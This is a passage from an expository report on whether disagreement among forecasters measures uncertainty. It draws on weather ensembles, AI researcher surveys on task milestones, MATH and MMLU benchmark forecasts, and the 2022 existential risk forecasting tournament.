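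Its weakness is that the width of the band depends on which years are in the record. The volatility of American inflation and output fell sharply in the early 1980s. A band calculated in 1990 from the previous 20 years would have included the oil shocks and been too wide for the calm years that followed. By 2007 those shocks had dropped out of the 20-year record, and the band reflected almost entirely calm years.

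A worked example shows how slowly the method learns. Suppose the typical miss has been 1 point for 20 years, and then a year like 2009 brings a miss of 6.7. The band gives no warning of it. Afterwards the record holds 19 ordinary years and one terrible one, and the typical miss becomes

√((19 × 1² + 6.7²) / 20) ≈ 1.8 points

The band is now 80 percent wider, and it stays that wide for two decades even if conditions return to normal immediately. Then it suddenly narrows when the bad year leaves the window, although nothing has happened to the economy.

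McNees also had a more basic objection than the choice of years, which was that forecasters may know an event is coming that has no close precedent in the record. When Ronald Reagan campaigned for large tax cuts in 1980, uncertainty about future tax rates rose, then fell in steps with the election and the votes in Congress. Forecasters could widen or narrow their ranges in response, but a range calculated from past errors could not adjust, because those errors included no such sequence.

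Using disagreement to gauge uncertainty also requires past forecast errors on comparable questions. Economists have these because they forecast inflation every quarter and its definition hardly changes. Researchers who ask when machines will first be able to do a certain job have no earlier errors to use.

### Weather ensembles, where spread is built to match error

Weather forecasters use the spread among forecasts to measure uncertainty. Since nobody can measure the current state of the atmosphere exactly, a weather service runs its computer model many times, each from a slightly different starting point consistent with the observations. Many services also vary the model's equations slightly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, has long used an ensemble of 50 such runs. Forecasters can be fairly confident about where a storm will go when nearly all the runs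 bring it to the same coast, but not when the runs scatter widely.

The spread among weather forecast runs is informative about uncertainty because the system's designers calibrate it. They choose the size of the disturbances to reflect what they do not know, compare the results with the actual weather, and adjust the system if the runs are too close together or too far apart.

They want the truth to behave like one more member of the ensemble. Statisticians call the members and the truth exchangeable if swapping any two of them would leave the joint probabilities unchanged. Someone given the 50 forecasts and the measured temperature, unlabeled and in random order, could not then tell which number was the actual temperature.

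To relate spread to error, let x₁ to x_M be the M forecasts, m their mean and y the outcome. If the forecasts and the outcome are exchangeable, every pair of these M + 1 numbers has the same expected squared difference, 2v, whether or not the pair includes the outcome.

The sample variance s² of the forecasts is the sum of their squared distances from m, divided by M − 1. It equals half the average squared difference between pairs of forecasts, so its expected value is v.

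For the error of the mean, the identity from the previous section applies: the squared error of the mean is the average squared error of the members minus the average squared distance of the members from their mean. The expected value of the first term is 2v, since each member differs from the truth as much as it differs from another member. The expected value of the second is v(M − 1)/M, because it divides by M where s² divides by M − 1. Hence

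expected (m − y)² = 2v − v(M − 1)/M = v(1 + 1/M)

and therefore

expected (m − y)² = (1 + 1/M) × expected s²

With 50 members, the correction makes the average squared error of the mean 2 percent larger than the average squared spread, so the typical error is only 1 percent larger than the typical spread. With ten members, the typical error is about 5 percent larger. The derivation does not assume that the members are independent or that any distribution is bell-shaped.

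Exchangeability also implies that if the M forecasts and the outcome are sorted by size, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places. It should therefore fall outside the ensemble with probability 2/(M + 1), or about 4 percent for 50 members. Meteorologists check this by counting how often the outcome lands in each place over many days. If it lands at the two ends too often, the ensemble is too narrow.

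Passing both checks on average is not enough, because an ensemble with the same spread every day could match the average error and still fail to distinguish predictable days from unpredictable ones. Meteorologists therefore also group the days by spread and check whether the typical error rises in step with the spread.

A panel of experts has no designer who could make its spread match its errors. In the common-error model, the expected squared difference between two forecasters is 2Var(e), and between a forecaster and the outcome it is Var(L) + Var(e). The truth is like one more respondent only if these are equal, which means

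Var(L) = Var(e)

For the condition to hold, the error that experts share would have to be exactly as large as the error that sets them apart. That could happen by coincidence, but there is no reason to expect it. Experts read the same reports, use similar methods and know roughly what their colleagues think, which makes their answers more alike without making them more accurate. The analysts in *Experts' earning forecasts* were far from meeting the condition, because they agreed far more closely with one another than with the results. In the euro area, disagreement about growth peaked in 2009 at a variance of 0.61, which is a standard deviation of less than 0.8 percentage points, whereas the consensus of late 2008 had missed by 6.7 points.

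Expert forecasts also differ in kind from runs of a weather model. Each run shows one possible future, whereas an expert who reports a median or best guess has already summarized the possible futures in one number. If ten experts held identical and perfectly calibrated beliefs about a very uncertain quantity, they would all report the same median, so their spread would be zero even though their expected error would be large.

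A single expert's probability distribution is therefore the closest thing in an expert survey to a weather ensemble. If the expert is well calibrated, random draws from that distribution are spread in the same way as the actual outcomes. Drawing from every expert's distribution in turn gives the pooled distribution, which is a more sensible candidate for measuring uncertainty than the spread of the experts' medians. The pooled distribution can still be too wide, and it can be far too narrow when every expert overlooks the same thing, as happened in 2008.

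One could try to correct a panel's spread as meteorologists correct an ensemble's, by estimating how many times larger the errors usually are than the spread, then widening the spread by that factor. But even if that ratio were constant and the errors followed a bell curve, estimating it to within about 10 percent would take some 50 independent outcomes. A weather service that issues daily forecasts might collect that many in several months, allowing for the resemblance between neighbouring days, whereas an annual survey with one question would need 50 years.

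## When AI researchers said machines would master specific tasks

AI surveys include forecasts about many separate tasks, though they have no equivalent of the question economists have been asked repeatedly for fifty years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to fold laundry, win at poker, prove new theorems and do other specific tasks. Enough time has passed to check a good number of the answers.

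### From three numbers to a date

The first survey went to researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied, or 21 percent. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and 738 replied, or 17 percent. For 2023 the organisers added four more publication venues and offered respondents $50, and 2,778 people replied, or 15 percent.

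*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers who answered the 2023 survey with those who did not. Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which could matter if people inside companies learn of results before everyone else. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues) still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

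Each respondent saw four tasks, chosen at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

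Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a curve that shows the probability rising over time. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to these points by minimizing the squared gaps in probability. They then average all the curves at each future year to get a pooled distribution. The consensus date is the year in which the pooled distribution reaches 50 percent.

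That date is not the median respondent's answer, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) points out. For writing simple Python programs, the median answer was 10 years among those asked for a number of years, but the pooled curve reached 50 percent after 8.2 years. The difference can be much larger when opinion is divided. If half a panel is sure a task will be feasible within 5 years and the other half is sure it will take at least 30, the pooled curve stays at 50 percent for 25 years, and adding one optimist or pessimist can move the consensus date by that much.

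Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers about whole occupations and human-level AI. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones barely changed the pooled results, but taking the median of the curves instead of their mean changed them a lot.

### Nine tasks and their outcomes

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities checked all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of them (Levermore 2023). The table shows seven of the tasks with his verdicts, and two mathematical tasks that AI has achieved since. The consensus is the pooled date, in years after the survey. The range runs from the median answer for a 10 percent chance to the median answer for a 90 percent chance, among respondents asked to answer in years.

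| Task | Consensus | Typical range | Achieved | Miss in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 3 | 2 to 6 | Not by February 2023 | At least 3.7 late |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 1 to 5.5 | By February 2023 | At most 3.1 late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 2 to 10 | Not by February 2023 | At least 1.1 late |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 6 | 2 to 10 | Not by February 2023 | At least 0.7 late |
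| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a person | 7.8 | 5 to 20 | By February 2023 | At least 1.1 early |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 8.2 | 3 to 20 | By February 2023 | At least 1.5 early |
| Turn a video of a scene into one from a new angle | 11.6 | 5 to 20 | By February 2023 | At least 4.9 early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 15 to 55 | November 2025 | 24.4 early |
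| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics (asked in 2023) | 27 | – | May 2026 | 24.4 early |

The misses in the table are based on when a task was publicly achieved, but the question was about when it would be feasible, which may be up to a year sooner. The misses could therefore be up to a year larger for tasks achieved earlier than forecast, and up to a year smaller for those achieved later. Allowing for this, Angry Birds is the only task in the table that clearly took longer than forecast.

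The forecast for the open problem comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' (2024) preprint on the 2023 survey. The question required AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem without further human input, and gave as examples the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Erdős conjecture can count because the Millennium Prize problems were only examples, but someone who insists on a problem of that rank would not accept it.

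Whether AI has mastered a harder mathematical task, proving publishable theorems routinely and autonomously, remains open to dispute. The consensus in 2016 was that this would take 43 years, and in 2023 that it would take 22. As worded, the task also requires AI to come up with the theorems, so proving conjectures that people had already posed doesn't settle the question.

### The Putnam forecast step by step

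The Putnam competition is a contest for undergraduates in North America. Its problems have known solutions, but most people who attempt them fail to solve them. In 2016, 45 researchers predicted when AI would match the best human entrants.

Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance gave median answers of 15, 35 and 55 years, or 2031, 2051 and 2071. Those asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 50 years gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 percent. The wording alone therefore moved the date for a 50 percent chance from 2051 to 2066.

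A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 5 and a scale of 7.3 years comes close to the first three points, though no gamma curve passes through them exactly. It gives probabilities of 6, 52 and 87 percent at 15, 35 and 55 years. When Grace and colleagues fitted such a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, the pooled probability reached 50 percent after 33.8 years, in the spring of 2050, which is earlier than the median of either group. This can happen when a minority give success by then a probability well above 50 percent and the rest give it one only a little below.

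In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its system DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 of 120 points on the problems of the 2024 competition. The result came 9.4 years after the survey and 24.4 years before the consensus date.

The respondents' typical range was 40 years wide, but AI reached the milestone more than five years before that range began. The curve above gives only a 1 percent chance of success by November 2025, and respondents who were asked for probabilities gave it a 5 percent chance within ten years.

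The forecasts improved as the event came closer. In 2023 the pooled curve for the Putnam task reached 50 percent within ten years, so the consensus was at most about 8 years too late. Most of that revision came before the last survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the average estimate of when the chance would reach 50 percent, excluding the most extreme answers, moved only 2.9 years earlier, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.9 years later to 10.8 years earlier.

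### Did wide ranges go with large misses?

Testing whether disagreement predicts error requires the spread of answers for each task, but the published tables give only medians for the narrow tasks. Grace and colleagues also plotted the span over which each pooled curve rises from 25 to 75 percent, but that span combines disagreement between respondents with each respondent's own uncertainty. The typical range in the table measures individual uncertainty, so comparing it with the misses tests whether that uncertainty, which is closely related to disagreement, predicts error.

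Respondents disagreed. In 2023, some of them estimated the chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. Adamczewski found that the middle half of their estimates ran from 30 to 90 percent.

Wide ranges go with large misses when both are measured in years. Among the eight tasks with a published range, the Putnam task has by far the widest range and the largest miss. But it was also forecast to take the longest, and both ranges and misses can be larger when the forecast is longer. Dividing the top of each range by the bottom removes much of this effect. The ratio is 3.7 for the Putnam task, slightly below the median of 4 for all 32 tasks. By this measure, respondents were no less sure about the Putnam contest than about transcribing speech, yet their consensus forecast was 3.6 times too long.

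Comparing only tasks with the same forecast is cleaner. Among respondents asked for a number of years, the median forecast for an even chance of feasibility was exactly 10 years for 15 of the 32 tasks. Seven of these had a range of 5 to 15 years, and the other eight had wider ranges. Levermore judged that two of the seven and four of the eight had become feasible within about 5.5 years, some 4.5 years ahead of the forecast. Tasks with wider ranges were early more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 38 percent of the time.

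Whether forecasts were too early or too late depended much more clearly on the kind of task. Six tasks arrived well ahead of the median forecast: transcribing speech, making video from a new angle, writing Python, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining a machine's moves in a game. Four were overdue: playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, playing Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics. The two mathematical tasks later arrived ahead of forecast too, by a much wider margin.

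In the terms of the common-error model, researchers shared one error about language and mathematics and another about games and robots. These errors ran in opposite directions, so they offset each other in the total. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be achieved by then, and 10 had been, but the experts had misjudged which tasks those would be.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Levermore rounded their probabilities to 10, 50 or 90 percent, so the sum is easy to reconstruct:

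- 24 tasks counted as 10 percent forecasts. The 6 that happened cost 0.81 each and the 18 that did not cost 0.01 each, for a total of 5.04.
- 7 tasks counted as 50 percent forecasts and cost 0.25 each, for a total of 1.75.
- 1 task counted as a 90 percent forecast, happened, and cost 0.01.

The total is 6.80, which divided by 32 gives 0.21. The six early arrivals account for 71 percent of it.

Levermore took some encouragement from finding that randomly shuffling the experts' forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. But shuffled forecasts still differ sharply from task to task, and those differences are arbitrary. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28 percent chance, matching the experts' overall expectation of 9 in 32, would have scored 0.22. The experts' ideas about which tasks would come first barely improved on that, although Levermore acknowledges that the rounding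 counts against them.

### How far the outcomes can be trusted

It is often unclear whether AI has achieved a task. The post *atari early* treated superhuman play on all Atari games as a milestone reached ahead of schedule, but Levermore later judged it unmet. Systems had become very good at StarCraft, but the question required them to see only a video of the screen. Someone at AI Impacts doubted that the Python and sorting tasks should count, because the questions required machines to do them in a particular way. Researchers may have been just as unsure. When AI Impacts asked about poker again in 2023, the consensus was that AI had yet to succeed, although Levermore had already counted the task as achieved.

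These verdicts strongly affect the overall score. In an updated version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, new verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole change came from explaining game moves, because the StarCraft forecast was 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task was achieved. Levermore was 90 percent confident that between 7 and 15 tasks had been achieved. If all the doubtful ones were among the 10 percent forecasts, the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34, or from good to worse than always answering 50 percent. The Putnam miss depends much less on such judgments, since no reasonable reading of the question moves the date by more than a year or two.

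Few people answered each question in 2016. The StarCraft question had the fewest respondents, 24, split between two wordings. Suppose the natural logarithms of the answers have a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of the answers fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median. Chance would then typically shift the median of 24 answers by a factor of about 1.3, turning a forecast of 6 years into 4.6 or 7.8. That is enough to explain the error in the StarCraft forecast. For the 45 people who answered the Putnam question, the typical shift would be a factor of 1.2, but the consensus was wrong by a factor of 3.6.

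Small groups make the measure of spread especially unreliable. If answers follow a bell curve, an interquartile range from 24 answers has a typical sampling error of about 24 percent, so modest differences in spread between tasks mean very little. The 2023 survey largely solves this problem, with about 250 estimates per task and a sampling error of about 7 percent. However, most of its forecasts have had only three years to come true.

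Some tasks may have had small ranges and small misses because they were nearly finished when AI Impacts asked about them, though the record supports this explanation less than one might expect. Respondents could agree on a near date for such tasks and be roughly right without any skill at judging uncertainty. Of the eight tasks with a median even-odds answer of 5.5 years or less, only four happened in time. Angry Birds had the nearest date and the narrowest range of all, but it was still unmet after the date by which the typical respondent had given it a 90 percent chance. Comparing only tasks with equal forecasts, as with the 15 above, also removes most of the problem.

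### Only early arrivals can be scored

If a task's forecast date is still in the future, we can measure the forecast's error only if the task was achieved early. In December 2026, 11 of the 32 tasks from 2016 still had forecast dates in the future. The bias is most severe for distant dates. If the consensus date was 34 years away and we check after 10 years, any error we can measure must be at least 24 years. A list of achieved tasks will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, and make long-range forecasts look worst, even if all the stated probabilities were perfect.

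Part of the apparent link between range and error comes from how tasks enter the list. Respondents give wide ranges for distant tasks, and a distant task can be on the list now only if machines mastered it far earlier than forecast. Distant tasks that take longer than forecast would balance these errors, but they will not enter the list for decades.

The remedy is to choose a date in advance and score every task on that date, including tasks machines have not yet mastered. Levermore did this for 2023, and the same can be done for the three tasks that the 2016 consensus placed more than 30 years away. The median estimates of the chance of success within ten years were 5 percent for the Putnam contest, 5 percent for publishable theorems and 1 percent for a bestselling novel. If these estimates were correct and the outcomes independent, the chance of at least one success within ten years was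 about 11 percent. One did happen in that time, so the forecasts look too cautious, but an 11 percent event is far weaker evidence of this than a 24-year miss seems to be.

AI solved an open problem less than three years after researchers predicted it would take 27 years, which adds to the suspicion. But this is not an independent case, because the same rapid progress in mathematical reasoning led to both results.

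Respondents' median probabilities for the first ten years add up to 12.9 expected successes across all tasks by the middle of 2026. Levermore had already counted 10 by February 2023, and the Putnam contest brings the total to 11. If at least two of the other 21 tasks were also achieved in those last three years, the respondents were too cautious overall. Scoring the ten-year forecasts fairly requires checking again whether each of those 21 has been achieved, including the robot and game tasks that were behind schedule.

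## Forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of when AI will master a task may take decades to check. A forecast of the best score on a fixed test by a fixed date can be checked on that date, however fast or slow progress has been. In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of this kind for each of the next four years. These were the first well-documented case of AI forecasters agreeing closely and all being wrong.

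### Two hard tests

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each with one final answer that a computer can check. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 percent. The best language model solved 6.9 percent of the full test.

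Hendrycks, Steinhardt and their colleagues doubted that models would improve quickly on MATH. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to solve 40 percent of the problems. The largest model they tested had 175 billion. They concluded that large gains would require new methods. They had tried having the model write out its working before it answered, but this made its answers worse.

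MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional practice. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for a psychologists' professional exam. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44 percent when the test appeared, compared with about 25 percent for guessing and about 90 percent for expert-level performance.

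### The 2022 round

Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, asked its forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on MATH, MMLU and two computer vision tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Of the vision tests, Something Something v2 measures how well programs recognise what happens in short videos, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10 measures how well they classify pictures altered to mislead them. The contest also included some questions about computing power. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and each gave a probability distribution.

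The crowd's forecasts for MATH were 12.7 percent in 2022, 21 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. These forecasts were optimistic by the standards of 2021. Steinhardt and Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, had both expected slower progress.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Best score (%) | Miss in points | Inside the crowd's 90 percent range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
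| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | 37.6 too low | No |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | 10.4 too low | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | 2.3 too low | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 66.6 | 3.8 too high | Yes |

The MATH score was in the far right tail of the crowd's distribution and almost matched the forecast for 2025. Planned Obsolescence notes that the crowd had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed even 20 percent. The MMLU score was also far out in the tail. The two vision results were near the edges of their distributions but within the ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5 percent. The two misses are therefore only moderate evidence of overconfidence, and the size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence.

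The crowd's distribution also limits how much its members could have disagreed about MATH. If it was a roughly bell-shaped average of the individual distributions, with a 5 percent chance of a score above 20, its standard deviation was about 4.4 points. The variance of a pooled distribution includes the variance of the forecasters' means, so the standard deviation of those means was at most about 4.4 points, less than an eighth of the crowd's error.

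### Minerva as a common shock

A single system, Google's Minerva, accounts for the forecast error on MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built it by training PaLM, a general language model, further on scientific papers and on web pages that contained mathematics. Minerva wrote out many worked solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer was used. This voting helps because mistaken solutions tend to end in different answers, while correct ones all end in the same answer.

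| Largest version, 540 billion parameters | Score on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| PaLM | 8.8 |
| Minerva (PaLM with further technical training) | 33.6 |
| Minerva with a majority vote among 64 solutions | 50.3 |

Further training added about 25 points, and voting added about 17. Larger models also scored higher, but even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1 percent without voting, which exceeded the crowd's forecast for the best system.

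In the common-error model, the common error L was about −38 points on this question. A forecast of 20 percent, near the top of what the crowd considered plausible, would have had an individual error of +7 and still been 30 points too low. A forecast of 10 percent would have been 40 points too low. The forecasters all had the same few published scores to work from, none above 7 percent, and the same discouraging extrapolation from the test's creators.

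Google released the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best score published before then was 6.9 percent. If Google had released the result a day later, the forecasters would have disagreed exactly as much, but the crowd's forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of 37.6 points too low.

MMLU scores rose more gradually than MATH scores, and they exceeded the forecasts without Minerva. DeepMind's Gopher had scored 60 percent by December 2021, already above the forecast for June 2022. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, a much smaller model, reached 67.6 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) notes that this exceeded even the 63.4 percent forecast for June 2023.

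The two misses may still have had a common cause. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, Lifland writes that on both benchmarks he underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. He also thinks he gave too little weight to how fast scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks soon after their release. Such mistakes would affect forecasts of both MATH and MMLU but not forecasts of computer vision, so the four benchmarks provide fewer than four independent tests.

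### Was the narrow spread an artefact?

Hypermind's software capped the standard deviation forecasters could enter and did not allow distributions with a long tail on one side. Lifland complained in 2021, before any results were in, that these limits made everyone's ranges much too narrow.

The limits of the forecasting software explain less of the error on MATH than on MMLU. Lifland had not used as wide a range as the software allowed for the 2022 MATH question. After the result, he estimated a 90 percent chance that the outcome of 50.3 would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. For MMLU, he estimated a 40 percent chance that more flexible software would have brought the outcome inside his 90 percent range.

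The software limited the width of each forecaster's distribution, so the ranges from this contest are poor evidence of how uncertain the forecasters were. But forecasters could centre their distributions anywhere, so the limits do not explain why their central estimates agreed.

Hypermind's display may partly explain the agreement. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) recalled that the site showed the current record and suspected that this pulled poorly informed forecasters down towards it. If so, the forecasters agreed partly because they shared an anchor, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of knowledge. The same could happen in any survey that gives respondents a baseline.

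Low pay could have had a similar effect. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000 over four years, or about $20 per person for each year's question, and people who spend little time on a question are likely to extend the published trend. But forecasters with better pay and better software were surprised too. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 on a platform without limits on the distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters' initial forecasts were also much too low.

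The objection therefore makes these forecasts a weaker test of calibration, especially for MMLU, where a wider range might have contained the outcome. It does little to change their value as an example of forecasters who agreed closely but shared a large error. Low effort makes the result less applicable to people who have studied a question carefully, though many expert surveys also pay respondents little or nothing.

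### The 2023 round

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes an hour-long exercise in which he and his research group looked up past rates of progress and listed ways to improve on the existing systems. He could also compare his numbers with those from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, where the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had opened on 4 July, four days after Minerva appeared. The table gives the medians from July 2022, in percent.

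| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Metaculus | 74 | about 82 |
| Steinhardt | 73 | 82 |
| Best score by 30 June 2023 | 69.6 | 86.4 |

The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus gave similar but slightly more optimistic distributions, so both scores were well inside them. Steinhardt judged Hypermind's MATH forecast the better one because its range was narrower and still contained the score, but the MMLU score was far outside Hypermind's distribution. Overall, he ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and well ahead of Hypermind.

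Hypermind's crowd had learned more from the first round about MATH than about MMLU. Minerva had made the old MATH forecasts untenable, and the crowd raised its median for 2023 from 21 to 64.1 percent. On MMLU it moved only from 63.4 to 72.5, or 5 points above the existing record. Even that record understated what known methods could do. Chinchilla scored 54.9 percent on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test, while Minerva scored 75.0. A model that combined their strengths would gain

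(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and reach 74.2 percent without any new idea. Steinhardt said publicly that Hypermind's median looked too low, about a month before its forecasts closed. Neglected forecasts from 2021 are unlikely to be the main reason, because they would have dragged the MATH median down much further.

OpenAI's GPT-4 raised the MMLU record to 86.4 percent, mainly through greater scale. The participant who recalled Hypermind's display had known this score months before the public did, and so did not forecast on the question. The crowd forecast therefore lacked what Barron and colleagues would call the most valuable kind of private information.

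Luck also contributed to the difference in accuracy between Hypermind's MATH and MMLU forecasts. The research that set the MATH record included a better method of choosing among solutions, which would have raised the score by about 10 points, to close to 80 percent, but the method relied on training data that the rules did not allow. If it had counted, Hypermind's median would have been about 15 points too low on MATH as well. Steinhardt's range would still have contained the score, since his 80th percentile was 84.

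The three sources disagreed by similar amounts on both benchmarks, but their average forecast was much less accurate on MMLU. Their medians spanned 9.9 points on MATH and about 9.5 on MMLU. The average of the three medians was 70.4 percent for MATH, less than 1 point too high, and about 78.8 percent for MMLU, 7.6 points too low. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, and the sources were not independent, since Steinhardt had raised his MATH median from 71 to 73 after looking at Metaculus.

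### What Metaculus's record adds

Metaculus opened its question after Minerva was announced, so its forecasters never had to predict the June 2022 score. Their success in 2023 shows that a crowd can adjust well to a surprising result once it is public, and that Hypermind's second MMLU miss was avoidable. It does not show that Metaculus would have predicted Minerva's result.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a contest that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts showed no bias overall, much as AI researchers' errors about language and robotics had offset each other in the 2016 survey. About 70 percent of the forecasts did better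 than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but their average score was well below the site's usual standard. In a broader review of its AI questions, Metaculus found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Forecasts can beat those baselines and still underestimate benchmarks as a group, which is the error that mattered in 2022.

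## The 2022 existential risk tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought 169 people together for four months of research and argument, from June to October 2022. Lack of effort is therefore harder to blame for its results than for the narrow agreement among Hypermind's forecasters, who earned little for their work. The XPT's many questions included forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, and only some participants answered each question. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, studies how to improve forecasts and wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run questions is associated with any particular view of long-run threats to humanity.

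The tournament also compared superforecasters with subject experts. If disagreement is a reliable measure of uncertainty, the gap between the two groups should give some warning that their forecasts could be wrong.

### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses these numbers, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters estimated the risk from AI, so there must have been more than 80. The experts came mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and specialised in different threats, including nuclear war and disease. Only about 30 AI specialists answered the questions about AI risk, and on some other AI questions, fewer than ten did.

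Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. Later, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Teams also wrote up the main arguments behind their members' forecasts.

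The institute could reward accuracy on questions about the near future. It couldn't do that for the year 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions scored best. The institute also gave prizes for good explanations. In its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, it asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction".

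Reciprocal scoring, like the spread of answers, can't detect an error that all the forecasters share, because it depends only on the distances between their forecasts. If the true chance of an event is 20 percent and the whole panel says 2 percent, a participant who predicts that the panel will say 2 percent gets a perfect score. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy, but also points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

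### Four months without convergence

At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13 and 12 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

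Over the tournament, disagreement on two questions about AI narrowed among the superforecasters and widened among the AI experts. Participants forecast when a single AI system would pass a set of demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation with an examiner trying to expose it as a machine. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38 percent, while that of the AI experts' rose by 35 percent. On whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, the superforecasters' standard deviation fell by 42 percent and the experts' rose by 207 percent.

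The figures for experts come from only nine and five people, so one person changing their mind could account for them. If five experts give probabilities of 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 percent and the last expert moves to 29, the standard deviation triples. The superforecasters' figures are more reliable because they come from about 30 people. But the superforecasters moved closer to one another without moving close to the experts. Their forecasts alone would suggest that the question had become less uncertain over the four months, even though the main disagreement, between superforecasters and experts, had not changed.

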